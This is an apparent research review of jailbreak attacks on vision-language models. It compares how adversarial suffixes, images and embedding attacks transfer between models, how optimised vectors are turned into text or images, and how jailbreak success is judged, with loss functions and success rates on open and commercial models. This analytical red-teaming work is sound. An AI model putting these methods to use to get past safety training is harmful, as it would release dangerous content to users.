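Gupta and colleagues tested whether text attacks transfer between 16 VLMs from Prismatic, a collection that combines different vision encoders with different language models. They optimised GCG suffixes on 25 harmful requests against two VLMs at a time and tested them on the other 14, with new requests and no image. They attacked eight pairs and repeated the attacks with three random seeds.

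Every pair produced a suffix that worked on some other VLMs. The same attack could succeed 0% of the time on one target and 100% of the time on another. Suffixes tended to work better on VLMs whose language model was from the same family as the attacked pair's, and the vision encoder made little or no difference.

The vision encoders could hardly have affected the results, since none of them had an image to process. The experiment in effect tested whether text suffixes transfer between language models that had been through VLM training. Transfer within model families is only weak evidence that text and vectors transfer differently, because soft prompts also transferred between fine-tuned relatives. The suffixes that worked across families are better evidence, because soft prompts had mostly failed there. Results across families varied widely, so text suffixes can transfer to an unrelated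 model but often don't.

### Images that work on one VLM and fail on the next

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found that adversarial images rarely transfer between VLMs. They used more than 40 VLMs, mainly from the Prismatic collection, and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and useful the answers were. The result is puzzling on this account because anyone can upload the same image to any VLM, so an adversarial image might be expected to transfer as text does.

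An image optimised on a single VLM always jailbroke that VLM within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on any other, even if the two shared a vision encoder or language model. Optimising one image against eight VLMs at once took about as many steps as optimising it against one. The resulting image worked on all eight, but failed on VLMs outside the group.

Attack images showed some transfer, but only between closely related VLMs. One test used four VLMs that started from identical weights, three of which then received additional training data. An image optimised on the VLM without the additional data reached a score of about 87.5% on that model and raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Another test optimised an image on a VLM after one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of the same VLM. After three passes, the score was about 40%,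 compared with about 30% without an attack. Attacking eight very similar VLMs together worked much better, bringing the score on most targets close to the maximum.

One VLM resisted even that attack. It started from the same weights as the others, but it was trained in two stages, like the original LLaVA, and the first stage trained only the connector (LLaVA's projector). In the other VLMs, the connector and language model were trained together from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how image information enters the language model is critical for transfer.

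Schaeffer's team also disputes a report by Niu and colleagues that ImgJP images optimised on three versions of MiniGPT-4 transferred to LLaVA and other VLMs. Niu and colleagues counted answers without stock refusal phrases as successes and did not report how often the target models complied without an adversarial image. LLaVA produced almost the same harmful answer when Schaeffer's team gave it one of the published example requests with no image. The reported success rate of about 25% on LLaVA was also roughly what Schaeffer's team saw from its own VLMs without an attack.

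Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, found the same problem with Chameleon, a different kind of VLM released in 2024. Like Q-MLLM, Chameleon replaces an image's vectors with entries from a fixed list, which blocks the gradient. The researchers therefore trained a small network, called a tokenizer shortcut, to approximate this step smoothly during optimisation.

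Their best universal images succeeded on 72.5% of 80 new requests with Chameleon-7B while the shortcut was in place. The table shows the results for two other models, also with 80 requests.

| Attack optimised on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Images | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| GCG text, 1 training request | 2.5% | 21.3% |
| GCG text, 10 training requests | 6.3% | 41.3% |
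| GCG text, 20 training requests | 5.0% | 7.5% |

LLaVA-1.6 complied with only one more request when given the attack images than with no attack. The text suffixes did better, but unevenly. The one optimised on 10 requests worked best of the three, while the one optimised on 20 did slightly worse than no attack.

Some of these images were a poor test of transfer because they depended on the shortcut, which fed the language model either freely varying vectors or a weighted mixture of the entries on the fixed list. When Rando and colleagues made a separate image for each request, the success rate was 70.0% with the free vectors and 71.3% with the mixture. When they removed the shortcut, so that Chameleon-7B processed the images normally, the rates fell to 0.0% and 47.5% respectively. The images made with free vectors therefore failed even on the same model in its ordinary form. Those made with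 the mixture are better evidence about transfer, and they also reached only 10.0% on LLaVA-1.6.

### Is an image an input or a representation?

Gupta and colleagues explain the transfer failures by treating an image as an attack on the model's representation. They see text as the real input of a VLM like LLaVA, and an image as closer to a disturbance of the model's internal state. The image enters through a connector that differs between VLMs.

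The mathematical argument doesn't establish that image attacks should fail to transfer between VLMs. It shows that attacks on the input transfer between networks that compute the same function, and pixels are an input to the complete VLM. If two VLMs respond to images in the same way, one could equally well conclude that image attacks should transfer. The explanation works only if VLMs respond differently to adversarial images even when they respond similarly to ordinary photographs, which experiments would have to test.

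The researchers have some evidence that connectors cause the difference. They passed 100 ordinary images through pairs of VLMs and compared the connectors' output vectors. No pair produced similar vectors. However, VLMs built on the same language model represented the images very similarly by that model's last layer.

They then took an image's vectors after the connector and optimised changes to those vectors against the language model alone. These attacks did transfer to other VLMs. This is an embedding attack in the usual sense. It is much like CoE-Attack's front block, but starts from an image's vectors instead of word embeddings.

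This success is better explained by similar language models than by similar connectors. The attack doesn't use the target's connector, so it depends on how the language models respond to a given vector, and two language models fine-tuned from the same original should respond in much the same way. The paper's abstract instead attributes the success to VLMs having sufficiently similar representations after the connector, but the comparison of connectors found no pair with such similar representations. Two connectors can turn the same photograph into different vectors even if both language models would respond identically to either vector.

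If this is right, embedding attacks could transfer better than images between VLMs that share a language model. Schaeffer's team found that images failed to transfer between such models, and Gupta's team found that changes to the vectors after the connector could succeed. Between VLMs with unrelated language models, embedding attacks would still have the same problem as the soft prompts.

### Images that do transfer

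Later work has produced images that transfer more widely. UltraBreak, the attack by Cui and colleagues, optimises one image on Qwen2-VL-7B, a VLM from 2024, and then uses it on other VLMs. At every optimisation step, it rotates the image by up to 15 degrees, resizes it by up to 20%, and places it at a random position on a blank background, so only patterns that survive these changes are useful. It also penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels and limits extreme pixel values.

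The other main change is the loss. The usual loss rewards only the exact tokens of the affirmative target. UltraBreak instead takes the model's predicted probabilities $p_t(v)$ for the next token and averages the embeddings $E_v$ of the whole vocabulary accordingly:

$$\mu_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\,E_v$$

It then compares this average with the embeddings $e_j$ of the target's tokens, to which it adds a little random noise:

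$$\mathcal{L}_{sem} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - \cos\Big(\mu_t,\ \sum_{j \geq t} a_{t,j}\,e_j\Big)\right)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the target, and the weights $a_{t,j}$ set how much the current position should resemble each of the target's remaining tokens. Suppose the target begins with "Sure" but the model is more likely to output "Certainly". The new loss gives some credit for "Certainly" if the two words have similar embeddings, whereas the usual loss gives none.

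The image comes with a fixed text prompt that asks for a list of steps and specifies how the answer should begin. The table shows how often UltraBreak succeeded on AdvBench requests, both in full and with some parts removed. UltraBreak optimised the image on Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Model | No attack | Text prompt only | Without image restrictions | With the usual loss | Complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
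| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.4% | 10.2% | 63.3% | 57.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 51.5% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 17.3% | 30.0% |

The image contributed little to LLaVA-1.6's success rate, the highest in the last column, because the text prompt alone succeeded on 91.2% of requests. The results on the other models are more convincing evidence of transfer. On GLM-4.1V-9B, a 2025 model from a different developer, the text prompt alone had no effect, and adding the image raised the success rate to 30.0%.

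Cui and colleagues used a milder set of requests to test commercial models. The success rate rose on three small models from 2024 and 2025, from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. It barely changed on GPT-5 (24% to 26%) and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team suspect that the model they used to optimise the attack was too small, because in their other tests attacks generally transferred better from larger models and to smaller ones.

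### Do the two explanations conflict?

The UltraBreak paper argues that earlier attacks failed to transfer because images optimised on a jagged loss settle into solutions that suit only one model. It plots how the loss changes as an image moves in two random directions. With the usual loss and the image restrictions, the plot was jagged, with many scattered low points. With the new loss, it was much smoother.

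Their own results suggest that the image restrictions matter at least as much as the new loss. On the four AdvBench targets other than Qwen2-VL-7B, the average success rate was 29.9% with the new loss and no restrictions, and 40.2% with the usual loss and the restrictions. The new loss alone still worked well on Qwen2-VL-7B, but much of that success did not carry over to the other targets. The plots are also limited evidence, because they show only two directions out of 150,528, the number of values in the image.

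The importance of restrictions fits a suggestion by Schaeffer and colleagues that images might fail to transfer because the attacker has too many ways to succeed. An image has far more possible versions than a suffix, so an optimiser can easily find one that exploits the peculiarities of one VLM, or of eight together. They expected reliable transfer to require better constraints.

The two explanations conflict about what an attacker can achieve with images. UltraBreak's images worked on VLMs with different connectors and different language models, so dissimilar vectors after the connector are not enough to prevent transfer. If differences between connectors made transfer impossible, neither a smoother loss nor a restricted image would help, since neither changes the target model.

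But the explanations fit together if VLMs agree about recognisable content and disagree about fine pixel noise. Random rotations and resizing destroy fine noise, and Cui and colleagues observed patterns resembling letters in the images that survived. They suggest that VLMs respond to these patterns because developers train them to read text in pictures. FigStep, which writes the request in an image, supports this idea. On another set of requests, it succeeded an average of 66.5% of the time across the five VLMs other than Qwen2-VL-7B, compared with 40.6% for no attack. The argument about representations would predict that such images transfer, because they would act as ordinary inputs. Nobody in these studies tested the idea directly, for example by checking whether UltraBreak's images produce more similar representations across VLMs than unrestricted images do.

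Of the two arguments, the one about representations is more relevant to embedding attacks. UltraBreak computes its loss using one model's embeddings, but it still produces an image, which every VLM can process in its own way. An embedding attack instead produces vectors in one model's coordinates. A smoother loss might prevent some overfitting, but it wouldn't make those coordinates meaningful in an unrelated model. Embedding attacks also have no obvious equivalent of rotating a picture to find content that every model recognises. The closest restriction would be to keep the vectors near those of real words, which would make the attack more like a text attack.

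### Moving a prefix and a suffix together

None of these studies tested whether a joint prefix-and-suffix attack like CoE-Attack transfers from one VLM to another. Gupta's team tested the transfer of soft prompts placed before the request and, separately, of altered image vectors. The other teams tested images or text suffixes, and UltraBreak uses a fixed text prompt.

The nearest comparison is UMK, an earlier attack that optimises an image and a text suffix together. Cui and colleagues ran it on Qwen2-VL-7B and tested the result on the same five other VLMs. It succeeded on 70.0% of AdvBench requests with Qwen2-VL-7B but on an average of 5.2% with the others, compared with 6.0% without an attack. On the requests they used for FigStep, the corresponding rates were 97.8% and 20.0%, the latter half the success rate without an attack.

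The suffix in UMK may have failed to transfer, even though ordinary text might be expected to, because the optimiser adapted it to the image. If the image produces most of the attack's effect on one model, the suffix only has to supply the rest, and it may be of little use on a model that the image doesn't affect. CoE-Attack's blocks could depend on each other in the same way.

The transfer of CoE-Attack would be fairly easy to test. MiniGPT-4-13B, InstructBLIP-13B and LLaVA-1.5-13B all contain versions of Vicuna-13B, so they take vectors of the same width and at least partly share an origin. The blocks would need more optimisation than the 40 steps on four requests that Yin and colleagues use in training. Transferring each block separately would also show whether the suffix works without its prefix.

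## Can the optimised vectors be turned into text or images?

Most chat services accept text and images but not vectors. An attacker who converts optimised vectors into text or an image can send the result to these services, and to models with different embedding spaces. But conversion changes the vectors, and the attack may depend on information lost in the process.

### Why rounding loses the effect

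The simplest conversion is rounding, which replaces each optimised vector with the nearest token embedding. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) defines it as

$$\text{Proj}_E(\tilde{e}) = \arg\min_{e_v \in E} \|e_v - \tilde{e}\|_2$$

where $\tilde{e}$ is the optimised vector and $E$ is the table of token embeddings. Rounding finds the token at the smallest distance, but the attack needs the token with the lowest loss.

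Suppose a toy model has two-dimensional embeddings and only three tokens, *blim*, *tork* and *wug*. Someone wants to add one vector $(x, y)$ that makes the model answer in rhyme, and the loss is

$$L = 0.1(x-2)^2 + 9(y-1)^2$$

The best vector is $(2, 1)$, where the loss is zero. Moving away from it vertically raises the loss 90 times as much as moving the same distance horizontally.

| Token | Position | Distance from (2, 1) | Loss |
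|---|---|---|---|
| *blim* | (2, 0.4) | 0.6 | 3.24 |
| *tork* | (4, 1.1) | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| *wug* | (0, 3) | 2.8 | 36.40 |

An optimiser that starts at *blim* moves up by 0.6 and reaches a loss of zero. Rounding then returns the vector to *blim*, which undoes all of the improvement. Rounding to *tork* would have kept most of it, even though *tork* is more than three times as far from the optimised vector as *blim* is.

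Real soft prompts often round back to their starting tokens too. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) examined soft prompts trained for harmless purposes on six models, including GPT-OSS and Nemotron. In each model, 84% to 100% of the vectors were still closest to their starting token. Training can still change a prompt's effect greatly. One prompt reached 78% after 40 updates, compared with 2% for its random starting point. A vector always rounds back if it has moved less than half the distance from its starting token to the closest other token.

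Other optimised vectors end up far from every token embedding. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) cites a finding by Bailey and colleagues that soft prompts lie outside the usual distribution of token embeddings. Rounding such a vector to the nearest token changes it a lot.

Even the best available tokens may be a poor substitute for optimised vectors. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) argues that ordinary token embeddings serve general prediction, so they carry less information about any particular task than vectors optimised for it.

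*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tested the effect of the token constraint on a harmless task, getting models to answer in German. With 20 free vectors in place of 20 tokens, Gemma-2-2B answered 29 of 30 prompts in German and Qwen3-1.7B answered 28. The paper concludes that searching over tokens had limited the method. However, doubling the strength of the target reduced Qwen3-1.7B's count to 21, because the model often produced no text.

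### Rounding at every step

An attacker could instead round during the optimisation, so that the search accounts for the available tokens. PEZ, introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), keeps an unrounded vector and rounds it to the nearest token embedding at each step. It computes the gradient at the token embedding but applies it to the unrounded vector, so small updates can add up until another token becomes the nearest.

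In the toy example, the gradient at *blim* moves the free vector upwards. The vector passes $(2, 1)$ without stopping, because PEZ computes the loss only at tokens. Once the vector is closer to *wug* than to *blim*, the gradient at *wug* moves it back down. With small steps, PEZ would alternate between *blim* and *wug* for a long time before it reached *tork*.

PEZ has found useful prompts for image generators but has done badly at jailbreaks. It failed in Zou and colleagues' tests, and *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) also reports that it underperformed. In *Efficient Indirect LLM Jailbreak via Multimodal-LLM Jailbreak*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured its success rate at about zero for every type of harmful request.

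Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *JailBound*, round the text at every step too, but they also optimise an image. Their target is a change in the VLM's internal representation instead of an affirmative opening. They first train a linear classifier at each layer to predict from the representation $h$ whether an input is unsafe. The classifier gives them a direction $v$, perpendicular to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and an average distance $\varepsilon$ to a point on the safe side. The attack then aims for

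$$h_{\text{target}} = h - \varepsilon v$$

JailBound aims to make the harmful input produce a representation that the classifier would label safe. It changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 and optimises a 20-token suffix. For each suffix token, it moves the embedding by 0.0005 times the gradient and picks the nearest token.

The published algorithm keeps no free vector for the text between steps, so any movement too small to reach another token is lost. In the toy example, the first step from *blim* would cover 0.0054 and round straight back. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* warns that this kind of search can stagnate when tokens are far apart. The gradients in a real VLM may be large enough to avoid the problem, and the suffix did have an effect in JailBound's tests on 1,719 requests with images:

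| Input | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73.1% | 30.7% | 57.7% |
| Suffix only | 80.4% | 66.2% | 82.1% |
| Image only | 82.0% | 54.8% | 74.0% |
| Both, made separately | 88.3% | 80.4% | 91.4% |
| Both, optimised together | 94.4% | 91.4% | 97.2% |

The result on Llama-3.2-11B is weak evidence about the attack, because the model already complied with 73.1% of the requests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 2025, is a better test. On that model, the suffix alone more than doubled the attack's success rate, and optimising the suffix and image together added 11 points compared with optimising them separately. But the experiment didn't test free vectors in place of the suffix, so it doesn't show how much rounding lowered the success rate.

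Song, Wang and colleagues also report that their classifiers were 100% accurate, which they take as evidence of a clear internal safety boundary. If they measured accuracy on the training examples, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a linear classifier with several thousand inputs can separate 1,719 examples with almost any set of labels. Removing the term that aims for the target lowered the success rate from 91.4% to 82.7%, which is better evidence that the target matters.

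### Using an image to find a suffix

Niu, Sun and colleagues obtain text less directly, by optimising an image and converting the vectors it produces. They suspect that free vectors round badly because nothing keeps them near word embeddings, and they expect a vision encoder trained on captioned images to keep its vectors closer to text.

To attack a text-only model, they find a VLM built on it. They use MiniGPT-4 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and InternVL2.0-8B for InternLM2.5-7B. They optimise an image on 15 harmful requests of one type, with the usual affirmative target, and take the vectors that reach the language model. For each vector, they list several of the nearest tokens, then pick at random from these lists to make several candidate suffixes. Five tokens at each of 32 positions, for example, would give about 2 × 10²² possible suffixes.

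The rounding error was measured by converting vectors to text, embedding the text again and comparing the result with the original vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.17 for freely optimised vectors and 0.63 for vectors from images, equivalent to angles of about 80 and 51 degrees. Rounding therefore changed the image vectors much less, but still a lot.

This is compatible with Neo and colleagues' finding that image vectors are much longer than token embeddings and have no evident connection with the nearest word, because cosine similarity ignores length and a vector can point roughly towards a word that has nothing to do with the picture. The explanation based on captions is incomplete, because CLIP learned to match images with the output of its own text encoder, not with the embedding table that the language model uses.

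The table shows success rates on new requests of the same type, as judged by Llama Guard 2, and the time taken to prepare each attack.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Time | InternLM2.5-7B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt converted to text | 33.2% | 0.32 hours | 53.1% | 0.40 hours |
| GCG | 74.7% | 11.2 hours | 49.7% | 6.5 hours |
| Image vectors converted to text | 84.7% | 0.37 hours | 84.6% | 0.42 hours |

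The image route's speed advantage over GCG is convincing. The success rates are harder to compare, because GCG produced one suffix and the image route produced several. Niu, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that using many candidates greatly improves the results.

Using several candidates also helps to explain why their attack seems to improve after conversion. In one test, the optimised images succeeded on 80.1% of new requests when given to the VLM, and the suffixes made from them succeeded on 85.0% when given to the language model. Rounding probably didn't make the vectors better. A fairer measure of the loss from rounding would compare one image with one suffix.

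The claim that the image route consistently beats every alternative is also too strong. In tests of the suffixes on other types of harmful request, GCG did slightly better on Llama 2, at 80.1% against 78.6%. On HarmBench, an attack combining a prompt template with random search came close to the image route, with 67.5% against 72.0% on Llama 2 and 61.2% against 63.0% on InternLM2.5.

### Translating vectors into sentences

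Rounding converts each vector to its nearest token separately, so the result is rarely a sentence. *ASETF* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to translate all the vectors together into readable text.

They begin with an ordinary embedding attack that optimises 20 vectors after the request, but they add a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to keep the vectors distributed like real token embeddings. It compares the vectors $\phi$ with the embeddings $x$ of 100 randomly chosen tokens:

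$$L_{mmd} = \overline{k(x, x')} - 2\,\overline{k(x, \phi)} + \overline{k(\phi, \phi')}, \qquad k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2}\right)$$

The bars denote averages over pairs, and $k$ measures how similar two vectors are. The penalty falls when the optimised vectors are as similar to the tokens as the tokens are to one another. It applies to the vectors as a group, so it doesn't force any single one to be close to a word. It also has little effect on a vector that has already drifted far away, because $k$ drops quickly with distance, from 0.61 for vectors one unit apart to 0.01 for vectors three units apart.

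The translator is GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Wang and colleagues train it on pairs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences. GPT-J receives the first sentence as ordinary text and the second as embeddings from the model under attack, with random noise added, and learns to write the second sentence as text. A small extra layer converts the embeddings to GPT-J's width. In the attack, the harmful request replaces the first sentence and the optimised vectors replace the second.

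Training with noise helps GPT-J handle vectors that don't match any word exactly. But the noisy training inputs all come from real sentences, whereas an optimised block may not be close to any sentence. GPT-J's output is then a guess, and its training rewards accurate reconstruction, not a successful attack. It may produce fluent text that fits the request but lacks the vectors' effect.

Wang and colleagues attacked four text-only models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, and report higher success rates than existing methods, with less computation and more fluent text. They judged success by searching for refusal phrases and by using GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also trained a single translator on the embeddings of several models, and report that its suffixes worked on ChatGPT and Gemini. These results are from early 2024, so they are weak evidence about the current versions of those services.

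A successful translation doesn't prove that the vectors' information survived, because a language model given the request might write a helpful suffix anyway. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) controls for this problem on a harmless visual task. It has a VLM describe its own trained soft prompt in words, tests the description as an ordinary prompt, then repeats the process without the soft prompt. The difference between the two results shows how much the vectors contributed. For a jailbreak, the equivalent control would be translating random vectors alongside the same request.

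### From a chosen embedding to an image

An attacker can also choose an embedding and look for an image that produces it. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) does this using only CLIP, the vision encoder, and not the language model. The attacker starts from noise or a harmless photograph and changes the pixels until CLIP's output is close to its output for a harmful target, then pairs the image with a vague request about whatever it shows. The optimisation takes 10 to 15 minutes on the type of GPU offered in free tiers.

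The experiments used four kinds of target: a harmful phrase encoded by CLIP's text encoder, a picture of the phrase, a picture of a harmful object, and a picture showing both the phrase and the object. Three people judged the answers.

| Target | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of text | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of object | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

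Every picture target is reachable, because the target picture itself produces exactly that embedding. No image is guaranteed to produce the embedding of a text target. Shayegani and colleagues point out that CLIP puts images and text in separate regions of its embedding space, a separation known as the modality gap. They suspect that an image pushed towards the text region becomes unlike anything the VLM learned to interpret.

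Some content is also harder to convey. Images worked better when the target showed physical objects than when it contained verbs or abstract words, probably because CLIP learned mostly from pictures of objects. In a separate test with harmless instructions hidden in images, LLaVA followed an instruction to speak like a pirate in 62% of attempts at a low-randomness setting, but revealed its initial prompt in only 3%. Part of the difficulty is that VLMs learn to describe images, so they may read an instruction in a picture without following it.

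Free vectors are harder still to reproduce, because the projector can reach only part of the embedding space. In the 13-billion-parameter version of the original LLaVA, where the projector is a single matrix, that part is flat and has 1,024 of the 5,120 dimensions. For a target vector pointing in a random direction, the closest possible output captures on average

$$\frac{1{,}024}{5{,}120} = 20\%$$

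of its squared length, which gives a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. LLaVA-1.5 has a non-linear projector, so its outputs form a curved surface that may pass closer to some targets. An optimised vector isn't random, and an image might produce a similar effect without a close match. Still, an attacker can't count on finding an image for any vector they choose.

More pixels wouldn't remove this limit. Eight image vectors depend on only 8,192 numbers from the encoder, while a 336 × 336 image already has 338,688 adjustable values, so the projector is the narrower constraint. For all 576 vectors, the encoder produces 589,824 numbers, which is more than the image's adjustable values, so the pixels also limit the result.

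### Writing a request into an image

In *Con Instruction*, Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025) optimise an image so that its last vectors resemble the token embeddings of the harmful request itself. For a 12-token request, they use the last 12 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image vectors. They need the vision encoder, projector and embedding table, but don't run the language model during the optimisation.

Success depends heavily on how resemblance is measured. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, minimising only the Euclidean distance or only the difference in direction succeeded on less than 3% of requests. Minimising both together succeeded on 33.2% of one set and 27.5% of another. A likely reason is that image vectors start out much longer than token embeddings. Shrinking a vector brings it closer to a short target even if it points the wrong way, while matching only the direction can leave it far too long.

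Geng and colleagues tested the images alone and with a short helper text that contained nothing harmful. They let each model answer five times and counted a success if GPT-4 judged any answer harmful. The table shows their results on AdvBench with VLMs from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Request as text | Image alone | Image and helper text | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.6% | 27.5% | 72.0% | 71.6% |
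| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.7% | 74.2% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| InternVL-13B | 8.5% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 40.0% |
| InternVL-34B | 4.3% | 42.7% | 60.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen-VL | 1.3% | 59.2% | 76.3% | 75.8% |

A perfect match might make the attack less successful. If the last 12 image vectors exactly equalled the token embeddings, the language model would receive the same vectors as from the written request, which LLaVA-1.5-13B nearly always refused. The other 564 image vectors might still change the answer. But the attack seems to work partly because the image vectors are close enough to the token embeddings to convey the request without triggering a refusal.

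A test of LLaVA-1.5-13B's internal activations supports this. Geng and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise harmful requests from the activations at one of the model's later layers. The classifier was 87.2% accurate on written requests and 72.4% accurate on requests converted into images.

When the image was the only input, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a relevant answer to only 42.7% of requests, compared with 91.7% for the 13B model. Much of the smaller model's apparent safety therefore came from failing to understand the image. The match is also fragile, since adding strong random noise to the images reduced the success rate on LLaVA-1.5-13B from 81.3% to 5.9%, although weak noise made little difference.

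FigStep, which writes the request in a picture, did almost as well as Con Instruction on three of the five VLMs and needs no gradients. Con Instruction's main advantages are that text-recognition filters can't easily read its images and that the method also works for sound. On Qwen-Audio, its audio clips succeeded on 61.4% of requests without helper text.

### What an attacker gains from conversion

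An attacker who can feed vectors into a model has little reason to convert them to text or images. Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attacks reached a cumulative success rate of 100% on Llama 2, while the soft prompts that Niu, Sun and colleagues converted to text reached 33.2%. The tests used different judges and numbers of attempts, so the gap doesn't measure how much conversion lowers the success rate, but it does suggest that the drop can be large.

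Converting the vectors into text or images is useful against models that accept only those inputs. Niu, Sun and colleagues made suffixes with InternVL2.0 and tried them on other models. The suffixes succeeded on 77.1% of requests with Mistral-v0.3, 70.5% with DeepSeek-R1, 48.7% with Grok-3 and 20.1% with DouBao 1.5. The researchers don't list success rates for the requests without suffixes alongside these results, so some of the requests may have succeeded anyway.

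JailBound's transfer results include a comparison with no attack. With the attack, the average success rate rose from 31.9% to 75.2% on GPT-4o, from 18.8% to 70.1% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 20.5% to 56.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results varied widely between types of request. For illegal activity, the rate rose from 1.0% to 49.5% on GPT-4o but stayed at 1.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 81.4% of financial advice requests without the attack.

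All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. The closest evidence on later commercial models comes from UltraBreak, which optimises an image without aiming for a chosen embedding and had almost no effect on GPT-5.

Instead of converting vectors, an attacker who has a similar open model can search for text or pixels from the start, by running GCG on that model or optimising an image directly for an affirmative answer. Neither method has to reproduce a particular vector, which may be impossible and isn't needed for a jailbreak. The image route to a suffix is worthwhile mainly because it takes much less time than GCG. *Jailbreak in Pieces* and Con Instruction are worthwhile mainly because they don't need to run the language model during optimisation.

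CoE-Attack's vectors would be especially difficult to convert. The natural approach is to turn the prefix into an image and the suffix into text, but Yin and colleagues optimise the two blocks together, so an error in one could weaken the other. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image as 576 vectors, so the eight prefix vectors would be accompanied by 568 others that could interfere with the attack. JailBound avoids this problem by optimising a real image and real tokens together.

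## How good are the answers that a successful attack obtains?

An attack can count as successful even if the answer is useless to the attacker. Suppose an attacker asks a VLM how to do X and gets past the refusal. The model may start to comply and then stop, repeat itself or refuse. It may write a page of confident instructions that don't work or that concern something else. Or it may explain X as well as it could have without safety training. All of these answers can count equally toward a single success rate.

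The difference matters especially for embedding attacks, because they optimise only the opening of the answer. The rest depends on how well the model continues the answer while the attack vectors are still in its input.

### What the judges count

Besides accepting gibberish, the phrase search that Schwinn and colleagues used can miss harmful answers, because it counts any answer with a stock apology as a failure. Some models mix warnings with compliance. Yin and colleagues quote an answer from a safety-trained version of LLaVA-13B that agrees to the request, warns that the act is a serious crime, and then gives the steps.

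Schwinn and colleagues score each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1 with a classifier, toxic-bert. The classifier often misses subtler toxicity, so an insult with no useful content may score higher than calm, accurate instructions for a crime.

Yin and colleagues use GPT-4 Turbo as a yes-or-no judge, which should reject unrelated suggestions and empty promises. An answer that gives detailed harmful content counts as a success even if it has a disclaimer or a hypothetical framing, and the rules don't require the details to be correct.

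Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score each answer five times on a 1-to-5 scale and averaged the scores to reduce noise. They subtracted the target model's score without the attack, so that an attack gets no credit for requests the model already answered.

The table shows how each method should treat four kinds of answer if it works as intended.

| Answer | Phrase search | Toxicity classifier | Yes-or-no judge | 1-to-5 scale |
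|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, then gives nothing | Success | Usually low | Failure | Low |
| Fluent, but about something else | Success | Depends on wording | Failure | Low |
| Detailed and relevant, but wrong | Success | Depends on wording | Probably success | Possibly high |
| Detailed, relevant and correct | Success | Depends on wording | Success | High |

The 1-to-5 scale records more detail than a yes or no, but averaging scores over many requests loses some of it. A rise of two points could mean that half the answers went from 1 to 5, or that all went from 1 to 3. The attack would produce many useful answers in the first case and perhaps none in the second. The middle scores are also hard to interpret. In the shortened examples that Gupta and colleagues print, a speech that calls for violence and then rejects it scores 3. A muddled reply to a request for a post encouraging self-harm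 scores 4, although it ends by advising readers to seek help.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a benchmark to address such problems. Its requests call for specific harmful information, and its judge scores how useful the answer is. Under the judge's instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, the judge first decides whether the model refused, then scores how convincing and how specific the answer is, each from 1 to 5. If unsure between two scores, it should give the higher one.

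That last instruction favours the attacker, and a convincing answer can still be wrong. Even so, the StrongREJECT paper reports that earlier methods significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with its own judge and human judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that StrongREJECT performed consistently well on two datasets and that a classifier from HarmBench was also competitive. It concludes that the design of the evaluation matters as well as the judge model.

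False positives especially inflate the results of weak attacks. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of the truly harmful answers but also counts 30% of the others as harmful. If an attack really succeeds on 40% of requests, the judge reports

$$0.95 \times 40\% + 0.30 \times 60\% = 56\%$$

If the attack's true success rate is 5%, the judge's labels still give a rate of about 33%. The stronger attack succeeds eight times as often, but its measured rate is less than twice as high.

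### Fluency and toxicity under an embedding attack

Schwinn and colleagues checked whether their attack damaged the text by measuring its perplexity. For an answer with tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

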